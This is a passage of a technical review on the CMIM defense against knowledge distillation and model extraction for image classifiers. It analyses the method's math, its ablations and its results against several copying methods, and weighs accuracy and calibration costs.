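The exponential makes large values dominate the average, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. The paper's Theorem 1 states that M_y approaches the true maximum as ω goes to infinity.

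The proof traps M_y between two bounds. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so M_y is never above the maximum. For the lower bound, keep only the part of the integral over a short interval of length δ that contains the best power. If m is the lowest CMI in that interval, then

M_y ≥ m + (1/ω) · ln(δ/β)

The logarithmic term vanishes as ω grows. If CMI changes continuously with the power, m then rises to the maximum as the interval shrinks.

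A separate theorem establishes this continuity by computing the derivative of CMI_y(α). The derivative is the average variance of −ln p_{x,α}(i) minus its average covariance with −ln s_{y,α}(i), all divided by α. The variance and covariance are computed for each image, with the class i drawn from p_{x,α}, and then averaged over the images of class y. At an interior peak, the two averages are equal.

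A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so CMIM averages over N sampled powers:

M_y ≈ (1/ω) · ln[ (1/N) Σ_i exp(ω · CMI_y(α_i)) ]

The derivation spaces the powers evenly between 0 and β, but the algorithm draws them at random for each pass over the data. The difference probably matters little, because CMI varies smoothly with the power.

How well this approximates a maximum depends on the size of the CMI values. The result lies between the mean and the maximum of the sampled values and can fall short of the maximum by up to ln(N)/ω. With N = 25 and ω = 25, settings from the paper's ablations, the shortfall can reach 0.13 nats, which is large compared with the CMI of a trained network.

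If the CMI values at four powers are 0.0004, 0.005, 0.008 and 0.003, the soft maximum with ω = 25 is 0.0042, which is close to the mean of 0.0041 and about half the true maximum. If all four values are a hundred times larger, the soft maximum is 0.74, close to the true maximum of 0.8. The penalty therefore acts on the largest CMI value when the outputs of a class are widely spread, but on roughly the average over the powers once the outputs are concentrated.

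Yang and colleagues tracked the CMI of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 validation images during training. It started low because an untrained network gives similar outputs for every image, rose over the first few passes through the training data as the classes separated, and then fell.

### Replacing the class means

The class mean s_{y,α} causes another difficulty because it depends on the outputs for every image of the class, while a training step uses only a small batch. A batch of 128 images from 100 classes contains on average 1.3 images per class, too few to estimate CMI.

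CMIM solves this with a device from Yang and colleagues. It introduces an auxiliary distribution Q for each class and power, stored separately from the network. For any Q,

E[KL(p_{X,α} ‖ Q) | Y = y] = CMI_y(α) + KL(s_{y,α} ‖ Q)

This holds because ln(p/Q) = ln(p/s) + ln(s/Q). Averaging the first term over the images gives the CMI. The second term depends on the image only through p, whose average is s, so it averages to the divergence of s from Q. That divergence is zero only when Q equals s, so minimizing the average of the left side over Q gives exactly the CMI.

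Training now has two sets of unknowns, the network's weights and the auxiliary distributions, and each is easy to improve while the other stays fixed. With fixed distributions, the divergence for an image depends only on that image's output, so a graphics processor can compute the divergences in parallel. With fixed weights, the best Q is the class mean, which can be estimated from a separate sample of images in the class. A poor estimate makes the expected divergence too large by KL(s_{y,α} ‖ Q), but never too small.

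For a batch B, where B_y contains its images of class y, the loss is

J = (1/|B|) Σ_{(x,y)∈B} H(y, p_x) + (λ/ω) Σ_y (|B_y|/|B|) · ln[ (1/N) Σ_i exp(ω · d_{y,i}) ]

Here d_{y,i} is the average of KL(p_{x,α_i} ‖ Q_{y,i}) over the images in B_y. Since B_y often contains a single image, the soft maximum mostly applies to individual images rather than class averages. Training therefore pushes an image's output toward its class mean especially strongly when the two are far apart.

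### The training procedure

A programmer could implement the method as follows.

1. Choose λ, β, ω and N, and initialize the network as usual.
2. At the start of each pass over the training data, draw N powers at random between 0 and β.
3. Before each training step, take a small sample of training images from every class and run it through the network. Raise the outputs to each of the N powers, rescale them to sum to 1 and average them by class. Store each average as Q_{y,i} and treat it as a constant.
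4. Run the training batch through the network, compute J and update the weights with one step of gradient descent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every batch, and return to step 2 for the next pass.

After training, the owner discards the powers and the auxiliary distributions and keeps an ordinary classifier whose outputs need no further processing.

Ye and colleagues note that such alternating updates must converge if one ignores the randomness of the samples, though not necessarily to the best solution. In practice, drawing new powers for each pass slightly changes the loss that the procedure is minimizing.

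They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and chose the one with the lowest CMI that maintained or improved accuracy. They do not give the number of images per class in step 3. Yang and colleagues used eight, and kept 99.99% of the old distribution at each update to reduce noise. That smoothing would not work in CMIM, because the powers change with every pass. A pass over CIFAR-100 takes 391 batches of 128 images, so by the end of it only about 4% of each distribution would come from the new power.

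The paper's list of defense settings has no entry for CMIM but has one for "ISTM", a name that does not appear among the compared methods. The ISTM entry includes a binary search that is not part of CMIM's algorithm. ISTM may be an earlier version of CMIM, and anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to find out which version produced them.

### How much the settings matter

Ye and colleagues varied β, N and ω on CIFAR-100 for one pairing, a VGG-16 teacher and a ShuffleNetV2 student. With label smoothing, this student reaches 72.65% accuracy, with a spread of about 0.18 points over three runs. The table shows the effect of ω when β = 2 and N = 25.

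| ω | Student accuracy (%) | Difference from the label-smoothed student (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.65 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72.67 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 72.55 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 72.56 | −0.09 |
| 15 | 72.55 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 72.52 | −0.13 |
| 25 | 72.53 | −0.12 |
| 30 | 72.52 | −0.13 |
| 40 to 200 | Training failed | – |

They take the minimum accuracy at ω = 20 and 30 as a sign that these values approximate an infinite ω well, but the evidence is too weak to show this. Accuracy varies by only 0.15 points across the tested values of ω, less than the spread of the baseline, and at ω = 10 it is only 0.04 points above the minimum. At ω = 1, the soft maximum is close to a plain average over the powers, and it seems to protect the teacher almost as well. Taken literally, Yang and Ye's definition makes the teacher trained with ω = 2 distillable, because its student beats the label-smoothed one by 0.02 points.

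Ye and colleagues explain that the failures at ω = 40 and above come from numerical overflow. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything above about 88 is too large to store, and at ω = 40 a divergence of 2.2 nats reaches that limit. A common remedy is to subtract the largest exponent before taking the exponentials and add it back after the logarithm. This gives a mathematically identical result without overflow, so the limit of ω = 30 comes from this implementation, not the method.

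The student at ω = 25 scores 72.53%, the same score the standard loss achieves for this pairing in the paper's main comparison. This suggests that the main comparison also used β = 2, N = 25 and ω = 25, at least for this teacher.

With N = 50 and ω = 25, student accuracy fell noticeably once the upper limit β reached 1, which is what the defense is meant to achieve. Ye and colleagues suggest that large values of β may destabilize training or penalize CMI too heavily. A simpler explanation is that the penalty doesn't cover the published outputs when β is below 1. When β is well below 1, the penalty also misses part of the range between 0.25 and 0.75, where an ordinary ResNet-50's CMI peaks. Unstable training should affect the teacher's accuracy, which the ablation omits.

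Student accuracy also fell steadily as N increased, with β = 2 and ω = 25. Ye and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of powers is enough, although the steady decline seems to favor a larger number.

None of the ablations varies λ, the weight on the whole penalty. Increasing λ from 0 would show how much protection minimizing CMI adds to what an ordinarily trained teacher already has against the same student.

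### Why earlier defenses might leak

Ye and colleagues found that students could beat the label-smoothed baseline with every earlier defense they tested. To explain this, they plotted CMI against the power for protected versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. Each earlier defense reaches a relatively high CMI at some power, while CMIM keeps CMI low at every power plotted. According to them, a copier who finds the right temperature can extract information that the published outputs seem to hide.

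The curves are good evidence that the training reduces CMI, but weaker evidence that it makes the classifier harder to copy, because CMI includes misleading variation as well as useful variation. Yilmaz and Keles found that a nasty teacher's outputs varied within a class hundreds of times as much as an ordinary network's, yet students trained with the standard loss learned far less from them.

The Stingy Teacher has a high CMI for a different reason. When a copier raises the temperature, the teacher's outputs approach a uniform distribution over the classes it keeps, and those classes differ between images. Suppose the teacher keeps ten of 100 classes for each of two images from the same class, and nine of the kept classes are the same for both. At very high temperatures, each kept class has a probability of 0.1, and CMI approaches 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07 nats, whereas an ordinary network's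 CMI would fall to zero. Truncation removes most of the scores but makes it easy to see which classes were kept at any temperature.

A direct test of the explanation would compare each defense's peak height with how far its best student exceeds the baseline. The plots alone do not establish that the two are related.

### Concentrated outputs and confident ones

A teacher can have low CMI without being overconfident. If it returned (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every image of a class, its CMI would be zero even though it was only 70% confident. A teacher with nearly 100% confidence can still have nonzero CMI, because its small probabilities can vary from image to image.

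Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mean entropy of ResNet-50's outputs on CIFAR-100 test images, which is 0.064 after ordinary training, 0.102 with CMIM and 0.152 with label smoothing. CMIM therefore gives less confident outputs than ordinary training, even though it concentrates the outputs of each class and its stated ideal is a vector close to the bare label.

The order of these values is probably informative, but their scale is unclear. The paper gives no unit, and values in nats would not fit its other results. Entropy in bits is always at least twice the probability outside the top class, so a mean of 0.064 nats, or 0.092 bits, would require a mean confidence above 95%. The ordinary network is right on 77.81% of test images, so its calibration error would be above 17%, but the paper reports 9.42%. The entropies may instead be fractions of the maximum entropy for 100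 classes.

Label smoothing also pulls the outputs of a class together, as Müller and colleagues found for a network's internal features, yet Ye and colleagues found that label-smoothed teachers can still be distilled. They conclude that compactness alone does not make a teacher undistillable. This seems to conflict with their starting argument, unless the outputs must be much more compact and stay so at every temperature.

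They also plot the outputs for three classes at a time, and CMIM's clusters lie close to the corners of the triangle, which represent the bare labels. The plots apply a power of 4 to every model's outputs. If this is a power and not a temperature, it sharpens the outputs and pushes almost all of them toward a corner. For example, it turns (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) into an output that gives the first class a probability above 0.9999. A copier looks for differences at powers below 1, which these plots don't show.

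### Images outside the training set

CMIM penalizes variation in the teacher's outputs only on training images. A copier who queries the teacher with those images gets its most concentrated outputs, but the objective does not directly control the outputs for other images.

Research on a related effect, neural collapse, suggests caution. Late in ordinary training, a network's last-layer features for the training images of a class often converge to a single point. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-10 collapsed for training images but not for test images. Larger training sets brought test images closer to collapse but left training images further from it. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) similarly warns that collapse in training does not guarantee good performance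 on new data.

These results concern features in ordinary networks, whereas CMIM acts on output probabilities. Two images with identical last-layer features must get identical probabilities, but a network can also give identical probabilities to images with different features.

The earlier CMI penalty offers closer evidence. Yang and colleagues measured CMI, divided by the separation between classes, on images not used in training. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty lowered this ratio from 0.053 to 0.042 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.0408 to 0.0392 for a VGG-13. Across seven networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the reductions ranged from about 3% to 21%, so the effect carried over to new images but was far from a collapse. CMIM penalizes many powers and may reduce the ratio further.

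Complete collapse by true class is impossible for a classifier that gets some images of a class right and others wrong. If all images of a class had the same output, they would have the same top prediction, so the classifier would get either all of them right or all of them wrong.

The variation that errors cause can be large. Suppose a network correctly identifies 80% of dogs and calls the rest cats, and is almost certain each time. The mean output for dogs is 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, and the CMI of the class is

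0.8 · ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 · ln(1/0.2) ≈ 0.50 nats

That is about sixty times the CMI of an ordinary ResNet-50 on its CIFAR-100 training images. On ImageNet validation images, Yang and colleagues measured a CMI of 0.815 nats for a ResNet-50 that misclassified 23.8% of them and 0.878 nats for a VGG-16 that misclassified 26.6%.

A less confident network's outputs would vary less. If the network gave the correctly classified dogs (0.55, 0.45) and the others (0.45, 0.55), CMI would be only about 0.003 nats. But such probabilities would give honest users almost no guidance, and the cross-entropy term in CMIM pushes training away from them.

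Hui and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment. If a network mapped every new image to the point of its correct class, its features would give the best possible classification. Their definition requires this for training sets of any size, even one of ten images.

They also describe a weaker form of collapse, in which each new image is mapped to one of a fixed set of points, but not necessarily the right one. A network can be built to do this by making its last layer encode only its own decision. A teacher's owner can achieve the equivalent by publishing only the predicted class. This removes all variation in the output among images with the same prediction, for both familiar and unfamiliar queries, but honest users lose the probabilities.

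### The missing proof

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that a CMIM teacher is undistillable and that their case is mainly empirical. Theorem 1 shows only that the soft maximum approaches the true maximum, and it does not bound what a student can learn.

CMIM needs the range of powers because real training leaves small differences between the outputs of a class, and a transformation can enlarge them. If CMI were exactly zero at T = 1, those outputs would be identical, no transformation could separate them, and penalizing other temperatures would be unnecessary.

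Powers are only one family of transformations, and dropping the true class before rescaling the rest can expose far more variation than any power does. A proof would have to bound the gain from every such transformation, for every student, and account for the similarities between classes that remain when CMI is zero.

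## How the protected teachers fared against students that adapt (2025)

CMIM has no proof behind it, so the case for it rests on how well students learn from the teachers it protects. Ye and colleagues tested eight kinds of protected teacher against seven distillation methods on three photograph datasets. There seems to be no broader comparison of these defenses. By the definition of a distillable teacher in *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024), every earlier defense failed in every pairing, and CMIM failed in none. But most of the margins are a few tenths of a point or less, so these results depend heavily on how Ye and colleagues trained the baseline and the students.

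### Eight teachers and seven ways to copy them

Five of the eight teachers are CMIM, the nasty teacher, the semantic nasty teacher, the Stingy Teacher (which kept a tenth of the classes) and a teacher trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing is not really a defense, but it can produce worse students. The other three defenses leave the trained network unchanged and alter the probabilities it returns. Reverse sigmoid perturbation does this with a fixed function. Maximizing angular deviation (MAD) looks for the change that turns a student's gradient furthest from its proper direction. The owner doesn't know the student's network, so Ye and colleagues used a small network with random weights in its place. Accuracy-preserving generative perturbation (APGP) trains a small extra network to make the changes.

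Three of the copying methods come from ordinary distillation, where the teacher's owner wants the student to succeed. They are the standard loss, decoupled distillation and DIST. DIST has the student preserve the relations between the teacher's predictions instead of matching their exact values.

The other four are meant for uncooperative teachers:

- High-temperature composition is one of the methods that Jandial and colleagues used against nasty teachers. It flattens the teacher's output until the false peaks nearly vanish, then mixes in the true label to restore the peak at the correct class.
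- The averager student learns from the teacher's average output for each label, which should dilute false peaks that differ between images.
- Markov knowledge distillation, from Yang and Ye, has a trainable component that transforms probability vectors.
- Knockoff Nets, as *MISLEADER* (2025) describes it, queries the teacher with a substitute collection of images and uses the teacher's predictions as labels. It is the only one of the seven that does without true labels.

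A student's accuracy can depend heavily on the distillation method. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 student taught by the nasty VGG-16 reached 6.24% accuracy with decoupled distillation, but 72.83% as an averager student.

### The best student under each defense

The table gives the accuracy of the best of the seven students, with its lead over the label-smoothed student in brackets. Ye and colleagues tested only the Stingy Teacher and CMIM on ImageNet, because they found that the other defenses needed too much computation at that scale.

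| Dataset | Teacher, student | Label-smoothed | CMIM | Stingy | Nasty | Semantic nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, VGG-11 | 71.94 | 71.87 (−0.07) | 72.09 (+0.15) | 73.44 (+1.50) | 72.28 (+0.34) |
| | VGG-16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.53 (−0.12) | 72.67 (+0.02) | 72.83 (+0.18) | 73.17 (+0.52) |
| | ResNet-50, VGG-11 | 71.94 | 71.86 (−0.08) | 72.13 (+0.19) | 72.03 (+0.09) | 72.32 (+0.38) |
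| | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 78.64 (−0.12) | 79.02 (+0.26) | 79.26 (+0.50) | 78.82 (+0.06) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 63.28 (−0.28) | 64.12 (+0.56) | 64.67 (+1.11) | – |
| | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 60.58 (−0.03) | 61.36 (+0.75) | 61.55 (+0.94) | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 70.89 | 70.69 (−0.20) | 71.02 (+0.13) | – | – |
| | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | 70.93 | 70.86 (−0.07) | 71.25 (+0.32) | – | – |

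(For the semantic nasty teacher in the first row, the paper prints 72.06% as the best result, but its own list includes a student with 72.28%. It also gives the first Tiny-ImageNet baseline as 63.53% in one place.)

The teachers with altered probabilities did no better. On CIFAR-100, the best student beat the baseline by 0.03 to 0.21 points under MAD, 0.10 to 0.90 under reverse sigmoid perturbation and 0.17 to 1.10 under APGP. Across the seven methods compared with CMIM, the best student beat the baseline in all 38 pairings, by a median of about 0.3 points. The margin was below 0.2 points in 15 of them.

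The strongest evidence for CMIM is that, in each of the eight pairings, the best student of the CMIM teacher is less accurate than the best student under any other defense, by 0.13 to 0.84 points. This ranking doesn't depend on the baseline, although a poorly chosen baseline could change which teachers count as distillable.

The Markov distillation results support the same conclusion. Markov distillation beat the label-smoothed student in 34 of the 38 pairings with other defenses, and in eight of those it was the only method that did. It failed in all eight pairings with CMIM, falling short by 0.20 to 1.29 points. Yang and Ye helped design both Markov distillation and CMIM, so they at least tested CMIM against the strongest attack they had.

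Two of the other results concern information that a teacher can leak even when its CMI is low. The averager student can still learn which classes resemble each other, but it ended 0.12 to 0.73 points below the baseline with CMIM teachers. Decoupled distillation, which can expose variation among the wrong classes, fell short by 0.03 to 0.96 points. Neither leak helped these students, although both methods were run with only one or two settings.

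CMIM also does little harm to students' accuracy. Excluding Knockoff Nets, the worst student of a CMIM teacher ended about three points below the baseline, whereas some rival methods drove individual students below 10%. This is to be expected if the CMIM teacher's probabilities are uninformative rather than misleading.

### Margins the size of the noise

On the two smaller datasets, Ye and colleagues trained each student three times and report each average with its spread. The results for the best students of CMIM teachers are as follows.

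| Teacher, student | Best copying method | Copying student | Label-smoothed student | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, VGG-11 | Standard loss | 71.87 ± 0.24 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 0.07 |
| VGG-16, ShuffleNetV2 | Standard loss | 72.53 ± 0.21 | 72.65 ± 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-11 | DIST | 71.86 ± 0.28 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | Averager | 78.64 ± 0.06 | 78.76 ± 0.08 | 0.12 |
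| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | DIST | 63.28 ± 0.05 | 63.56 ± 0.06 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | Decoupled | 60.58 ± 0.12 | 60.61 ± 0.15 | 0.03 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the shortfall is smaller than its standard error in four of the six pairings. Only the ResNet-34 result, at about six standard errors, is clearly more than chance. The ImageNet results have no reported spread and apparently come from single runs, so we can't tell how much of a difference of 0.07 or 0.20 points is due to chance.

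The same caution applies to the rival teachers. The Stingy Teacher counts as distillable with ShuffleNetV2 because of a lead of 0.02 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.16, so another three runs could easily reverse the result. The nasty VGG-16 trails its VGG-11 student by 1.50 points, or about fourteen standard errors, which noise can't plausibly explain.

Ye and colleagues anticipated this objection for one pairing, the DIST student of the CMIM ResNet-50. They concede that this student might seem to beat the baseline if you add the spread to its average, but argue that this comparison is unfair. Instead, they trained both kinds of VGG-11 student with the same five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, and compared them seed by seed.

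| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-smoothed student | 72.28 | 71.83 | 72.06 | 72.25 | 71.53 |
| DIST student of CMIM teacher | 72.01 | 71.74 | 71.93 | 72.12 | 71.27 |
| Difference | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The label-smoothed student scored higher in all five comparisons, by 0.18 points on average. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen only once in 32 attempts, and the consistent size of the differences makes chance an even less likely explanation. The shortfall is probably real for this teacher, student and copying method.

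The check works only because the two students' results rise and fall together from seed to seed. Their correlation is 0.97, which is surprisingly high for networks trained on different targets. Without the pairing by seed, the comparison would be much less clear, because the copying student with seed 4 beats the label-smoothed student with seeds 2, 3 and 5.

The baseline is also noisier across the five label-smoothed runs than in the main results. Their standard deviation is about 0.31 points, more than three times the 0.09 printed for the same student. The difference could be due to chance, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread. The 0.09 could also be a variance, as the paper labels it, which would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.30. The main comparison would then be noisier than it looks, and even more of the verdicts would be uncertain.

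Nobody has used paired seeds to check the narrower results, such as the 0.03-point shortfall on Tiny-ImageNet, or the competing methods that failed by a few hundredths of a point.

### How the baseline was chosen

Ye and colleagues tried 13 smoothing strengths, from 0.01 to 0.9, for the label-smoothed students. They write in the appendix that they "selected the value that yielded a classification accuracy exceeding that of all knockoff students", where "knockoff" means any copying student.

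Taken literally, this sentence makes the result circular. If they picked the baseline because it beat the copying students, the fact that it beat them is no evidence of protection. The sentence can't apply to the whole comparison, because students of every other defense beat the same baseline, so it presumably refers to the students of CMIM teachers. A more charitable reading is that they chose the most accurate of the 13 baselines and described the choice badly.

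Tuning the baseline is reasonable, because someone deciding whether a teacher is worth copying would tune label smoothing first, which requires no queries to the teacher. But choosing the best smoothing value by the same accuracies used in the comparison biases the baseline upward. If five of the 13 values are equally good and each three-run average has a standard error of 0.1 points, the highest of the five averages will be about 0.12 points too high on average, which is as large as most of CMIM's margins. Picking the best of seven copying methods inflates the copying students' accuracy in the same way, so the two effects partly cancel. A cleaner test would choose the smoothing value on separate images before training any copying students.

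### Students with fixed settings

The distillation methods got far less tuning than the baseline. On the two smaller datasets, the standard distillation loss used a temperature of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's output for every teacher. On ImageNet, the temperature was 1. Decoupled distillation was tuned over two combinations of weights, and the other methods used one setting each per dataset.

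A copier with labels can always get close to a tie with label smoothing by raising the temperature. High-temperature composition should have managed this, but it trailed label smoothing in all 32 pairings on CIFAR-100, by 0.23 to 2.62 points. The settings probably explain the gap. Jandial and colleagues recommend a temperature above 50, while Ye and colleagues used 20 and list a weight of 0.01. If that weight applies to the teacher's output, as in the standard loss, the students trained almost entirely on the bare labels. A copier who raised both the temperature and the weight would have recovered the baseline.

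The shortfalls under CMIM do not measure how much the defense hurts a competent copier. The students in the comparison used fixed temperatures, so whether a better student could gain a few tenths of a point is largely untested. None searched for the most revealing temperature for each class, although CMIM's penalty is designed to counter that search.

The list of methods also omits Zheng and Yang's improved method, which softens only the teacher's output, even though Yang is also an author of the CMIM paper. Also missing are the student networks of Kundu and colleagues and the second method of Jandial and colleagues, the sequence of contrastive models. In that method, the copier trains a new network to be accurate but to disagree with the nasty teacher's probabilities, then trains another that disagrees with the first, and combines their outputs into something much like the output of a normal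 teacher. This is a good example of a student designed with a particular defense in mind, because the copier uses the same training trick as the owner.

Nobody has designed an adaptive attack for CMIM. An obvious first attempt would use images outside the training set, which the penalty never covered. A copier could query the teacher with new photographs, or with blends of two training images, and give more weight to the queries where outputs vary most within a class. It is hard to say without trying whether that variation would help a student or just reflect the teacher's mistakes.

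Past results give some reason to expect that copiers will make progress. Yang and Ye distinguish a distillable teacher from one that is merely resistant to a specific method. They reported in 2024 that nasty teachers had resisted the best existing methods, but that Markov distillation made them fully distillable. CMIM teachers have so far shown resistance to seven specific methods, which is the weaker property. Even resistance to a specific method depends on the details of the experiment. In the 2025 comparison, decoupled distillation, a method from 2022, beat the baseline by 0.50 points with a nasty ResNet-50.

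The comparison also lacks an ordinary, unprotected teacher, so it does not show how much the students could have gained without the protection. In Yilmaz and Keles's experiments, a ResNet-18 student of an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.27% on CIFAR-100, about 0.6 points above the best student of the CMIM ResNet-50. The training recipes differ, so this gap is only a rough guide to how much CMIM lowers student accuracy.

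The Safe Distillation Box is missing as well.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent test of CMIM classifiers. Ye and colleagues published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and say their code is public, so others could run one. Ullah and Khojasteh proposed a competing defense in 2026 but compared it only with variants of itself. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies CMI for language models, which is a different problem.

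### A copier without labels

These verdicts all assume a student that already has the correct labels. Jandial and colleagues defend the assumption that a copier can get the owner's training data. The owner may have bought the data from a vendor who also sells it to others, someone may leak it, or it may overlap with a large public collection.

Shafran and colleagues disagree. They argue that a copier who already has the labels often has no need to steal a model, while one who has only the images uses the teacher mainly to label them. The label-smoothed student is the wrong comparison in the second case, because training it requires labels.

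Knockoff Nets students trained from CMIM teachers reached accuracies of 60.58% to 66.89% on CIFAR-100, 56.13% and 56.91% on Tiny-ImageNet, and 55.24% and 59.34% on ImageNet. They all failed by the definition, since a label-smoothed student does better. But someone who starts with unlabeled images and ends with a classifier that is about 67% accurate across 100 classes has gained a great deal from the teacher.

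CMIM loses its lead against Knockoff. In three of the eight pairings, the CMIM teacher's Knockoff student was more accurate than the one trained under any other defense tested. APGP did best on CIFAR-100, where its Knockoff students reached only 2.57% to 45.98% accuracy. These students must have trained on the full probabilities, because the APGP teachers' top predictions were right on more than 73% of test images, and a student that learned from those alone could hardly have ended at 2.57%. This suggests that a copier could get around APGP by discarding the probabilities and training only on the predicted class.

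None of the designs in the comparison blocks that route. Shafran and colleagues argue that no defense can stop a copier who has images from the right source without spoiling the model for its users.

The value of a model's labels depends on what labeling costs elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimated that commercial services would charge $2,000 to $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that 3,000 images from the right source can be enough to extract a model. With 3,000 queries, copying is cheaper than labeling the whole set if the owner charges less than about 80 cents per query. An attack that generates its own images and needs 20 million queries is cheaper only below about a hundredth of a cent per query. Charging per query therefore protects well against copiers who have no data, but does little to stop those who already have a few thousand suitable images.

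Ullah and Khojasteh counter that a copier who reads only the predicted class gets nothing that another equally accurate labeler wouldn't provide, and that the defense therefore succeeds once it removes the extra value of the probabilities. This is a fair way to define the goal, and it works well for photographs of dogs and motorcycles, which almost anyone can label. It is less reassuring for an owner whose labels came from years of expert work, because the predicted class may be most of what a competitor wants.

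### Copying from hard labels

Ullah and Khojasteh measured what the probabilities add for a copier without labels. Their copier submitted 50,000 unlabeled training images to an unprotected teacher, once each, and trained a ResNet-20 on the answers. On CIFAR-100, students reached 47.34% with the full probabilities and 47.01% with only the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, they reached 81.44% and 81.55%. The differences are within the noise, so dropping the probabilities cost this copier nothing. (All four students are far weaker than their teachers, probably because they trained for only 50 passes on images without the usual random crops and flips.)

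The near tie holds only for a copier who leaves the temperature at 1, where a confident teacher's output is almost a hard label. When Ullah and Khojasteh had the unprotected teacher return its probabilities at a temperature of 4, the student gained 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lost a point on CIFAR-10. A copier could produce the same softened outputs with the power transform. So a defense that makes the small probabilities useless might lower a label-free copier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about five points, while the other 47 points come from the predicted class.

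Soft labels may also matter more when queries are scarce. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator, so the copier needs no photographs from the owner's collection. With 5,000 queries and full probabilities, the attack produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 88.8% accuracy, against 93.9% for the teacher. Five earlier attacks reached only 10.7% to 13.4% with the same number of queries, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers report that their attack works better with soft labels than with hard ones. CMIM or a truncated output could therefore still make a good copy more expensive for a copier who pays per query, though nobody has measured by how much.

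Cryptographers have pursued a more ambitious attack, which recovers a network's weights from its predicted classes. The attacker looks for inputs on the boundary between two predictions and uses the boundary's shape to work out what the hidden layers compute. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels.

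No treatment of the probabilities can prevent this, because the attacker never uses them. For now, the threat to a commercial classifier is remote. The networks that Ito and colleagues copied have four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each, while a ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights and a different structure. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also finds that a single hidden unit that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper proposes recovering such units from later layers instead, which removes some of the difficulty.

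## What protection costs in accuracy, calibration and training time

Honest users need different things from a classifier's output. Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs. A user who only wants a name needs the top class to be right. A botanist who manually checks every photograph below 90% confidence needs the confidence to match the classifier's accuracy. Someone who plans to eat the mushroom needs the full distribution, because a 3% chance of a deadly species matters even if that species ranks third.

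All the designs keep most top predictions, but they treat the rest of the output very differently.

| Design | Top class | Confidence | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy Teacher | Unchanged | Slightly raised by rescaling | Right order for the kept classes, zero for the rest |
| Nasty teacher | Mostly kept | Clearly worse | Deliberately wrong |
| Semantic nasty teacher | Mostly kept | Not measured | Deliberately unrelated to resemblance |
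| Adversarial Sparse Teacher | Mostly kept | Not measured | False peaks |
| Safe Distillation Box, no key | Mostly kept | Not measured | Deliberately wrong |
| CMIM | Kept or slightly improved | Slightly worse | Typical of the class, with little about the image |

### Accuracy of the protected teachers

In their 2025 comparison, Ye and colleagues measured the accuracy of each protected teacher (in percent).

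| Training or defense | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.75 | 77.81 | 65.39 | 66.14 | 73.31 |
| Stingy | 73.75 | 77.81 | 65.39 | 66.13 | 73.30 |
| Nasty | 73.75 | 77.31 | 65.23 | 66.06 | – |
| Semantic nasty | 72.59 | 77.77 | – | – | – |
| MAD | 73.75 | 77.81 | – | – | – |
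| Reverse sigmoid | 73.71 | 77.63 | 65.21 | 65.91 | – |
| APGP | 73.84 | 77.56 | – | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 73.90 | 78.45 | 65.45 | 66.09 | – |
| CMIM | 73.84 | 78.72 | 65.99 | 66.93 | 73.69 |

Only the semantic nasty VGG-16 lost more than half a point of accuracy. The Safe Distillation Box lowers accuracy by about a point on plain images. In Yilmaz and Keles's own tests, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.26 points on CIFAR-100 but slightly raised a ResNet-50's.

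The nasty teacher loses little accuracy in this table partly because Ye and colleagues limited the drop in advance. They tried three weights for the term that distorts the probabilities and kept the largest one that lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, this weight was 0.001, a tenth of what Ma and colleagues used in 2021. The original nasty ResNet-50 lost 1.95 points on that dataset, compared with 0.08 here, but it also harmed its students far more. With the standard loss, its ShuffleNetV2 student ended 13.90 points below one trained on labels alone. The milder version left the same kind of student only 1.04 points below the label-smoothed baseline.

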